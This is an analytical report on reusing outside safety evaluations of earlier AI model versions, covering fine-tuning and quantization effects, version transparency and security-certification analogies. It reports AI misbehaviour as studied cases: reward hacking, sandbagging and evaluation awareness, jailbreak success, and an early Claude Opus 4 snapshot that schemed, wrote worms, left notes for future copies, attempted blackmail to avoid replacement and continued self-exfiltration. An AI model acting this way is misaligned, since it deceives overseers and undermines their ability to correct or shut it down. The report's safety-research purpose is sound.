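# Reusing third-party safety evaluations of earlier AI model versions

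## How an old evaluation can support a claim about a new version

A third-party safety evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation outside the company that built it. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research run these tests. Developers cite the results when they argue that a model is safe enough to release, often in a "system card", the safety document that accompanies a new model. Each result concerns one version of the model, defined by a fixed set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. If the developer trains the model further, it becomes a new version, even if the product name stays the same.

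Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks testing version A and finds that it can't break into a company network without human help. Three months later, the developer releases version B. By then the evaluator has shut down, so nobody can repeat the original test or ask its staff what they tried. The developer wants to claim that B can't break into company networks, and the only outside evidence is the evaluation of A. Reuse means citing that evaluation to support the claim about B.

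Reusing an old evaluation is sometimes clearly fine. If the new version differs from the old one only in how it formats dates, hardly anyone would ask for new cyber tests. But if the new version had three more months of training on programming and network administration, the old result would be much weaker evidence about it, and perhaps no evidence at all.

### What kind of claim the evaluation supports

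Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination of a company's records, technologies and claims that gives outsiders assurance. An evaluation alone provides less assurance. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI judged the science too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. A test can still support a particular claim, and the kind of claim matters a good deal when the result is reused for a new version.

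Safety arguments usually need a negative capability claim, meaning a claim that the model can't do something. A negative result is only as reliable as the elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks. When the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. A failure at 10 million tokens would therefore have reflected the budget as much as the model. The budget is part of the configuration, which is everything in the test besides the model's weights, including the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting, the safeguards, and the harness (the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes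 and try again).

A safeguard claim is about how well refusal training, filters and monitors withstand attack, so it only makes sense relative to a particular kind of attacker. Experts at UK AISI who tested GPT-5.5 found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from the model on every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to apply it more effectively. If they had used only simple prompting, they could have supported a claim only about unsophisticated attackers.

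The remaining kind, a propensity claim, is about how a model tends to behave when it could do otherwise, such as whether it deceives its users or deliberately underperforms. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes these claims harder to support. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, so it is unclear how the model would behave without that recognition. OpenAI explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensity claims, so anyone who reuses such a result has a weaker basis for doing so than with the other two kinds.

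### Reuse as an argument

To get from "the evaluator found that A can't do X" to "B can't do X", four things have to be true:

1. The test supported the claim about A in the first place.
2. Nothing that changed between A and B affects the claim.
3. The tests cover the abilities and uses of B that the claim is about.
4. The evaluator had reason to look hard for the problem.

The original test may have been unsound, even if its result was published. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, where a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. That error made the model look more capable than it was. Deliberate underperformance would make a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous kind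 of error for a safety claim.

Whether an old finding applies to a new version depends partly on whether the new version is more or less capable. Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If evaluators have shown that a stronger model can't do something dangerous, the finding should also hold for a weaker one, provided it is weaker at that particular task. But Anthropic described the next model, Claude Opus 5, as "substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board", so a finding that Opus 4.8 couldn't do something is poor evidence that Opus 5 can't.

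Coverage depends on the new version as well as the old tests. If the new version can operate a web browser and the earlier version couldn't, no test of the earlier version exercised that ability, however thorough the evaluator was. The evaluator's purpose also matters, because a clean result is informative only if the evaluator was looking for problems. An organisation that measured how fast a model writes code, and never mentioned sabotage, hasn't shown that the model didn't commit any.

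Suppose someone examines all this and comes away with modest doubts: 5% that the test of A was unsound, 5% that some change matters, 10% that the tests miss something about B, and 10% that the evaluator had too little reason to look. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real case. Each looks tolerable by itself. The chance that at least one premise fails, however, can be as high as their sum:

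$$P(\text{at least one premise fails}) \leq 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30$$

Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds whether or not the doubts are related. If two premises fail together, the sum counts that case twice, so it can be higher than the true figure but never lower. The true figure is exactly 30% if no two premises ever fail together, about 27% if the failures are independent, and 10% if they overlap as much as they can. Some overlap between poor motive and poor coverage seems likely, because an evaluator with little reason to worry about sabotage will probably also have written few sabotage tasks.

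The 30% is doubt about the argument, not the probability that B can break into networks. If a premise fails, B may still be harmless, but the developer can no longer rely on the old evaluation to support that claim.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the same calculation to part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Their example, about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, had seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the conclusion. (They list independence among the method's assumptions, but the bound doesn't require it.) With four premises, each still needs 98.75%, which is very high for a judgement like "the evaluator looked hard". They doubt that developers can reach such figures in practice, and think the exercise is useful partly because it shows which doubts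 matter most. In the example above, even complete certainty about the test of A and about the changes would leave up to 20% doubt, so extra effort should go to coverage and motive. Under the framework they applied, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the people building a safety argument record each doubt and what they did about it.

The sum also assumes that the four premises, if true, are together enough to establish the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that findings that are sound individually often can't be combined to support a conclusion. In one of his invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the source texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a product's drafts. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a controlling case, because neither study measured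 omissions. He proposes recording five things for each finding (the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period) and checking that they match wherever one finding is linked to the next.

When a developer reuses an old evaluation, the evaluation and the evidence about the new version have to address the same claim. Suppose the evaluator showed that the earlier version, A, couldn't attack a network when given tools, and the developer shows that the new version, B, scores no higher than A on a written cybersecurity exam. The exam doesn't measure what B can do with tools, so the developer still has to give a reason to think that exam scores track the ability to attack networks.

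### Why the question keeps coming up

New versions arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. The system card for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and Opus 5 followed in July. If an evaluation takes a month to run and write up, the model it describes may be the newest in its line for only another month or so.

The tests themselves are short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the durations that developers and evaluators have disclosed. It gives only a rough picture, because the compilation relied on an AI model with human spot checks and omits the many releases for which nobody published a duration.

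| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

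The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator was more than two weeks and at most three, which fits the upper end of the table. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. UK AISI says its automated tests take a few days, plus time for quality checks and reporting, while full expert attacks on a model's safeguards can take several weeks. Three working days leave time for automated tests. Apollo Research, which received its first copy of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, declined to give any formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

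Evaluators also often test a checkpoint, a version that the developer saved during training, so a published result may already concern an earlier version on the day the model is released. Ordinary practice therefore involves some reuse. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4.

Few organisations are available to do third-party evaluations. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as looking to "a handful of small third-party groups", mostly nonprofits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who know how tests of advanced models go wrong and hold no equity in the company, which further reduces the number of suitable groups. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access close to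 that of its own employees, but the access covered only six people, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### The case for reuse and the case against

Because there are so few evaluators, a team that spends three weeks confirming an old result on a barely changed model can't spend that time on a new model that nobody has examined. Brundage and colleagues point out that the cost of auditing rises with the level of assurance and that some of it will never go away, so it matters where the effort goes. Some of the expertise is also hard to replace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. If the only group that could run a certain biological test has disbanded, discarding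 its result would leave no outside evidence.

An old evaluation also provides continuity by serving as a baseline. If a new evaluator tests B with new tasks and gets a different result, the difference might come from the model or from the tasks. METR retested models for this reason when it changed its task suite and software. Developers already extend their own results in a similar way. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights but does more computation in parallel, and tests Pro separately where it thinks that setting could change the risk. Reusing results across configurations is easier to justify than reusing them for new weights, but the reasoning is sensible. European rules also excuse developers from a new outside evaluation in certain circumstances.

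The main objection is that reuse can make stale evidence look like independent assurance. The evaluator independently tested only A. The developer usually makes the inference from A to B, and it has an interest in the result. Readers who see a respected evaluator named in B's system card may wrongly assume that the evaluator made that inference itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption stops holding. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is stricter and recommends that developers evaluate each accepted update in the configuration they will deploy.

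Outsiders can't easily check the developer's step, either. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model users now get is the one described in the safety documents. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public information and a single scorer. The companies may keep better records internally, but readers of a system card don't have them.

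An old evaluation also provides only part of what a new one would. UK AISI had worked on earlier Claude models during development, and its findings led Anthropic to change the models' defences. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute didn't receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Old results may still be relevant to what Mythos 5.1 can do, but they can't reveal a new flaw in its safeguards while there is time to fix it. A developer that can cite last year's evaluation also has a little less reason to invite the evaluator back.

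Much of this objection concerns labelling, which a developer can easily address by stating who tested which version, when, and who drew the inference to the new one. The part about substance is harder, but evaluators can help with it before their work ends. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, asks them to record the criteria under which later users may apply an evaluation to new models, and the changes that should trigger a new evaluation. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) gives the underlying condition for robots that improve themselves, which is that safety evidence can be reused only while its assumptions and statistical bounds remain valid. If the evaluator in the opening case had recorded that its result assumed a certain token budget and no further training on network attacks, the developer of B could at least check those two assumptions without the evaluator's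 help.

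## What changes between versions and which results survive

Before citing the evaluation of A, the developer has to list what changed between A and B and work out which parts of the old result depended on what changed. Under Reynolds's rule, an update reopens only the links in the argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. The object is whatever the evaluator tested, such as one set of weights or a complete product. The conditions are the settings used in the test, such as the prompt and the tools. The assumptions are anything else the inference relied on, for example that human reviewers catch errors equally well whichever model made them.

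Suppose B has the same weights as A and a new system prompt. The evaluator's tasks and scoring are still sound, and so is the finding about A under the old prompt. The developer only has to show that the new prompt doesn't help B break into networks. Reynolds holds that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence whenever the tested build changes materially, so if the weights have changed too, the developer can reuse the test (its task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedure) but mostly not the result.

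Reynolds illustrates this with an imaginary law firm that tests an AI research assistant on 200 old requests of one type. One of the 200 memos is still defective after lawyers review them, and he counts this result as support for using the assistant on further requests of that type. He marks the same claim about a later build as "unresolved" because nobody has tested one.

### Further training and fine-tuning

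Further training can alter every weight in a model, so all three kinds of claim may no longer hold. The model may learn to do something it couldn't do before, refuse less reliably, or behave differently when it has a choice. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, can weaken refusals even when the examples are unrelated to them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it.

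Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how consistent this effect is. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets with all safety-related questions removed. Each run made five passes over 14,624 examples. They repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random elements of training, and saved 150 checkpoints in all. They gave the models 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, and an automated judge counted how many each model fulfilled.

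In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests the model fulfilled, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. Two Llama models whose training differed only in the seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes over the same data.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from the new material or from fine-tuning itself. They had the Llama model answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. The resulting models fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than the ones trained on human answers, so the damage seems to come mostly from the unfamiliar content or style of the data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems lowered safety substantially in two models, although less than training on harmful examples did.

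These numbers call for caution. A model can "fulfil" a request for hate speech with something essentially harmless, as one of the Llama models did. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the experiment above, found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges handle such answers unreliably. Its conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge. Many experiments have found an effect in the same direction, but a figure like 82% is weak evidence about any other model.

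These experiments measure refusal, which is the basis of many safeguard claims, and provide less evidence about capability. Fine-tuning on fourteen thousand general questions probably doesn't teach a model to attack networks, though fine-tuning on security work might. But a change in refusal can also make a capability result unreliable. If A scored badly on the cyber tests partly because it declined to try, and fine-tuning then weakened its refusals, B may succeed without having learned anything new. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a related result for models that take spoken input. After harmless fine-tuning, they could still detect harmful content but stopped refusing it.

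Propensity claims are no more likely to hold for a new version. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned across a range of unrelated queries. An evaluator who had tested the original model for deception would have had no obvious reason to expect a change in how the model writes code to affect the test's result.

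### Compressing the weights

Companies often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. The compressed version needs less memory and usually runs faster. Checking that its answers are still good doesn't establish that the safety results carry over, even though the model has had no further training.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether compressed models that keep their answer quality also keep their safety. The study covered six open models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. It compared 51 combinations of model and number format on answer quality and several safety measures, including how often the models refused harmful requests. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points. A tenth narrowly missed the cut-off for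 stable quality. Across these ten, refusal rates fell by about 11 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a compressed Llama model whose main quality score rose by 8.5 points.

AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods that store weights in 4 bits, accounted for seven of the nine clear cases of damage. The three mildest formats changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model. The amount and method of compression therefore matter a great deal, and a developer who compresses lightly can reuse earlier results with much more confidence. Kadadekar worked alone and relied on AI judges, but when a second, stronger judge relabeled 11,470 answers, none of the dangerous cases changed category.

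*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence on compression after training inconclusive. It cites an earlier study in which compressed models resisted attacks copied from other models better but failed more often against direct ones. It also mentions a finding that larger models behave more consistently across compression methods. This is some reason to expect compression to have smaller effects on the models that third-party evaluators usually test.

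Compression can also change a model's tendencies. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models compressed to 3-bit precision gave biased answers to between 6% and 21% of the test items they had answered without bias before compression. Standard quality measures didn't detect this change.

A finding that a model can't do something is more likely to hold after compression, because lower precision rarely adds ability. It may not hold if the evaluator tested the compressed version and the developer later releases the full one, which may be more capable. It may also not hold if A failed partly because it refused, and compression weakened those refusals.

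### Changes outside the weights

Many updates change parts of the product such as the system prompt or a filter, but not the model's weights. It's easier to say what these updates affect than what a weight change affects, because each of these parts has a known place in the product. There are fewer experiments on them, so much of what follows is reasoning about how the parts fit together.

A new system prompt can change what the model refuses and how it behaves by default, so safeguard and propensity claims should be rechecked. A capability claim should mostly survive if the evaluators used the best prompts they could devise instead of the developer's. Even irrelevant text can change individual results without moving the average much. In a dataset Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. The average score in a typical comparison changed by less than one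 percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points. Some of that change may be chance variation between runs, but a stable average doesn't show that the answers stayed the same.

New tools or a new harness mainly cast doubt on capability claims, because the model can now take actions that weren't available in the test. They also affect propensity claims, since an evaluator who never gave A access to a company's logs couldn't have learned whether it would delete them. The effect on safeguards is less obvious. A harness often shortens a long conversation or document so that the model can process it, and *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this compression can systematically weaken refusal. A developer might well record the compression as a performance improvement.

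If the developer changes the safeguards, claims about them need to be checked again. A change to the refusal training is fine-tuning, with all the consequences above. If only the filters and monitors around the model changed, a capability result still holds if the evaluator tested without them. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic reports some dangerous-capability scores as the highest across several internal snapshots, including variants with the safeguards removed. Nobody can tie such a score to the exact version that users get, but it is still useful for reuse because a later change to the filters can't make the model more capable than it was without any.

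Some filters are language models, often called guard models, and developers retrain these too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1% across four benchmarks. A claim about safeguards can therefore stop being true even if the main model's weights, prompt and tools haven't changed.

A larger reasoning budget puts earlier capability claims back in question, as UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks showed. It also makes a safeguard failure more serious, because an attacker who gets past the refusals receives a better answer. Its effect on a model's tendencies is harder to predict. Capability claims are easier to reuse when the budget is smaller.

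| Change from A to B | Claim that the model can't do something | Claim that safeguards withstand attack | Claim about how the model tends to behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Reopened: it may have new abilities | Reopened: refusals may be weaker | Reopened |
| Fine-tuning | Reopened if the data are relevant or if A's refusals lowered its scores | Reopened, even if the data are harmless | Reopened, including for unrelated behaviour |
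| Compression of the weights | Usually stands, unless A's refusals lowered its scores | Reopened, above all for heavy compression | Reopened |
| New system prompt | Usually stands if testers used their own best prompts | Reopened | Reopened |
| New tools or harness | Reopened | Reopened: inputs reach the model differently | Reopened: the model has new choices |
| Changed filters or monitors | Stands if the test ran without them | Reopened | Usually stands, unless the model notices the change |
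| Larger reasoning budget | Reopened | Reopened: a failure gives the attacker more | Uncertain |

"Reopened" means that the developer needs a further argument or a new test. It doesn't mean that the old finding is false.

### When nobody knows what the update changed

To apply Reynolds's rule, someone has to know which objects, conditions and assumptions an update has affected. The developer can usually work that out from a description of the change when the update adds a new tool, but often can't when it involves training. A change log records the training data, the method and the number of passes, but the rule depends on how the training changed the model.

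The two Llama models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of harmful requests would have had identical entries in any normal change log. Describing the training data doesn't help much either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that screening software can catch explicitly harmful training examples but tends to miss harmless-looking ones that weaken safety. According to earlier work summarised by Fraser and colleagues, the most damaging examples include ones with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation. A change log entry such as "improved formatting of answers" would therefore look harmless even if the new data had weakened safety.

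Kadadekar's measurements of compressed models' internals did not reveal which ones had become dangerous. The internal direction that researchers associate with refusal stayed almost unchanged in every compressed model he examined (a similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), including those that had largely stopped refusing. Three other internal measurements also failed to pick out the dangerous versions. Safety-related neurons absorbed more of the compression error than others, but this was true across the compressed models in general, so it did not help identify the dangerous ones.

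Reynolds allows for some of this. He wants more retesting when the change is more opaque, the stakes are higher or the claim is broader, and says a developer who can't find out what changed can make only a narrower or conditional claim. That seems right, but it means the rule saves the least work where developers would most like to save it, because a round of training puts almost every claim about the model's behaviour back in question.

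A developer could reply that nearly all of these experiments used small open models and fairly crude fine-tuning, whereas large companies mix safety examples into their training and check refusals afterwards. That may well prevent most of the damage, but the argument would then rest on the checks on B rather than on the change log.

### Whether outsiders can tell which version is running

So far the developer has been the one applying the rule. A customer, regulator or new evaluator who wants to apply it first has to know whether the model now in service is the one in the published evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they studied publishes enough information to determine this. They also looked at seven hosting services that run models for others.

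They scored each company on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement of old models, safety documents and similar matters, and recorded a source for each answer. When current documents weren't enough, they checked archived copies from up to a year earlier. They then tried to trace each company's latest public safety evaluation to the model it was offering. This required that the document name a unique version, that the version still be available, and that the methods be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the evaluation. When every company scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

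All nine companies give their models dated or numbered names, and eight keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit because some of its published scores come from other internal snapshots.

OpenAI documented GPT-5 at length, but the system card doesn't say which dated version produced its results. It reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months, so an undated evaluation of "deepseek-chat" could be about any of them.

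Hosting services add further differences. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service doesn't apply the same ones, so a safeguard test on one is weak evidence about the other. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the number format of each model it serves. A reader of an old evaluation would want this information because compression can affect refusals.

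All of this looks technically avoidable. Replicate, another host, identifies every deployed model by a hash, a string computed from the model's contents that changes if they change. An evaluator who recorded the hash could later confirm that the host was serving exactly the same model. When records are missing, outsiders can't easily run their own tests instead, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

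### How security certification sorts changes

Makers of security products have faced the same problem for much longer. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, an independent laboratory evaluates one version of a product and a national authority issues a certificate. When the maker later fixes a bug or adds a feature, the certificate, strictly speaking, still covers only the evaluated version. The procedure for handling such changes is called assurance continuity. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out the requirements, and national schemes have since moved to a newer edition. Sweden's scheme follows version 3.1, of February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

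Under the 2021 text, the developer starts from the certified version and describes every change to the product and to the way it develops the product. It then goes through the evidence from the original evaluation item by item to check whether each change affects the design documents, tests, user guidance or analysis of weaknesses. The developer also tests the changed product and puts its conclusions in an impact analysis report.

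The national authority reviews that report and decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate and publishes a short account of what changed. No independent evaluator has to re-examine the product, but a laboratory checks any changes to the development process. If the changes are major, an independent evaluator examines the new version, reusing the earlier results for the parts that stayed the same, and the authority issues a new certificate. Later changes are compared with this version.

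Suppose the certificate for a firewall covers its software but not the machine it runs on. Moving the software to a different machine would probably be a minor change if the interface between software and machine stays the same, and probably a major one if the interface changes. Renaming the product is a minor change, while adding a security function to the list that the certificate covers is a major one. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) gives further worked examples involving smart cards.

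CCDB states that no fixed method exists for telling minor changes from major ones, that a bug fix can be either, and that a change to a tiny part of the product can have far-reaching effects on assurance. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, asks developers who make repeated changes to check the total difference from the originally certified version as well as the latest change.

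AI developers need that precaution at least as much. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment on a system that rewrites its own instructions. Flawed test tasks led the system to add an instruction to skip a standard check of websites' identities. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Comparing only the last two versions would have missed the problem because both had the instruction.

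### Why weights are harder to sort than software

Evaluators can reuse old results in the firewall case because someone drew a boundary around the certified software and specified what crosses it. Engineers can trace which functions use a given piece of code, and the original evaluator organised the evidence by the same parts of the software. If neither the part that checks passwords nor anything that feeds into it has changed, the old tests of password checking are usually still good evidence. There are exceptions, which is why CCDB is so careful about bug fixes.

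A model's weights have no comparable part for attacking networks or refusing requests. The same weights contribute to answers on many subjects, and training on one subject can adjust all of them. The developer can list exactly which weights changed without knowing which behaviours changed. The item-by-item step in the impact analysis therefore can't do what it does for software, because the developer can't safely call any item of evidence about the old model's behaviour unaffected.

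This may improve. The audio experiment suggests that refusal is partly separate from recognising harm, and *RefusalGuard* describes a fine-tuning method that tries to preserve the internal structure behind refusal. In its tests on harmless maths data, the method preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning did. If something like it worked reliably on large models, a developer could argue that a given round of fine-tuning had left refusal unchanged. Internal measurements alone may not be enough to support that argument, since the refusal direction Kadadekar measured barely moved in models whose refusals collapsed.

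For now, a sensible way to borrow from the Common Criteria would be to sort changes to prompts, tools, filters and budgets by impact analysis, starting from something like the table above, and to treat any change to the weights as major until tests of the new version show otherwise. Even an unchanged version would need occasional review, because safeguard claims about AI models become outdated as attackers find new methods. Assurance continuity has a separate procedure for unchanged products in this position, called re-assessment, which the laboratory that did the original evaluation carries out.

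Abraham and Bucknall propose sorting updates partly by measured behaviour instead of by description. An update would trigger a full re-evaluation if it moved benchmark scores or refusal rates past a set threshold or introduced a new dangerous capability. For smaller measured shifts, the developer would have to update its documentation, and any change to prompts, filters, tools or budgets would go into a public log. This avoids guessing the effects of training from a change log. However, the proposed thresholds are only illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour outside those tests changed.

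## When outside evaluators tested a snapshot and a later version was released

Probably the most common kind of reuse happens before a model is released. An outside evaluator tests a snapshot (also called a checkpoint), the developer continues training, and the system card for the released version includes the evaluator's result. The two versions share a name and may be only days apart, so the reuse is easy to miss.

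### What Apollo found in an early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo mostly gave the snapshot a goal to pursue "at any cost", in situations where deceiving people would help it succeed.

The snapshot used strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. It tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It sometimes persisted in its deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also deliberately underperform when it learned that high scores would lead to its withdrawal.

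Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice, and judged that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. But it schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in the snapshot. Anthropic also noted that none of Apollo's tests used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and that some contained artificial details, such as a firm called "SocialMedia Co." These are good reasons to distrust the absolute rates, but they don't explain why this snapshot did so much worse than earlier models, which presumably faced similar prompts.

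### What Anthropic says it repaired

Anthropic attributes most but not all of Apollo's findings to a severe problem with early snapshots, which would obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a company places at the start of a conversation). In simulated environments, a snapshot playing a dark-web shopping assistant ordered fentanyl and stolen identities, and tried hard to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. They don't think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several other changes to the training besides restoring the dataset.

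The evidence that the repair worked comes from Anthropic's own tests. In a typical test, Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

The broader test was an automated audit. An AI agent posing as a user started from one of 207 instructions that staff had compiled, and usually exchanged 32 messages with the model. The agent could write system prompts, invent tools and rewind the conversation to try something else. Another Claude model scored each conversation on ten measures, including deception and self-preservation. Anthropic collected 414 conversations with the final Opus 4. Some gave the model an apparent chance to evade its safeguards, and Anthropic compares these to Apollo's tests.

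On this basis, Anthropic believes the final model's behaviour in such scenarios is "roughly in line with other deployed models". It also says it has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

One reason to want more than this is that Anthropic used a few prompts from the audit in training, to reduce the behaviour the audit had found. Anthropic expects this had little effect on the audit's validity, because the prompts were few, the auditing agent adapts to the model's refusals, and Anthropic added new instructions that approached the same behaviour from other angles. That's probably right, but the training could have fixed the behaviour in situations like the audit's and left some of it in situations like Apollo's.

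The other reason is that Anthropic itself reported problems with the final model. In one scenario, the model learned that a new AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its only options were to attempt blackmail or accept its replacement. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the replacement shared its values, and it did so more often than previous models. When the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late. Anthropic describes such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, but more common than in earlier models. This is hard to reconcile with "roughly in line", although the two statements may cover different scenarios.

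Eleos AI Research, an outside group, interviewed an intermediate snapshot about its possible welfare and consciousness, then checked that its findings still held for the final model. Anthropic doesn't report a similar check by Apollo.

An accurate citation of the case would attribute each claim to its source: Apollo found frequent scheming in an early snapshot, Anthropic says it largely fixed the cause, Anthropic's own tests of the final model support this, and Apollo's tests haven't confirmed it. Apollo could have checked the fix without a whole new evaluation by rerunning a few scenarios, or someone else could have reviewed the audit transcripts, much as METR later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

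### Why bad findings and good findings carry over differently

Apollo's result shows that Anthropic's training process can produce a model that schemes readily. That is still true after Anthropic's later changes, and it matters for later models because a developer that leaves out a dataset once can do so again. But the result doesn't show how often the released model schemes. Anyone who cites Apollo's advice as a verdict on the released version of Opus 4 is also reusing an old evaluation, in a way it doesn't support.

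The released model needs its own test because a repair can be general or narrow. A general repair removes the behaviour everywhere. A narrow one removes it only in situations that resemble the new training examples. Suppose that, before any testing, someone is 70% confident that a repair is general. A general repair passes any fair test, and a narrow one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the confidence becomes:

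$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3q}$$

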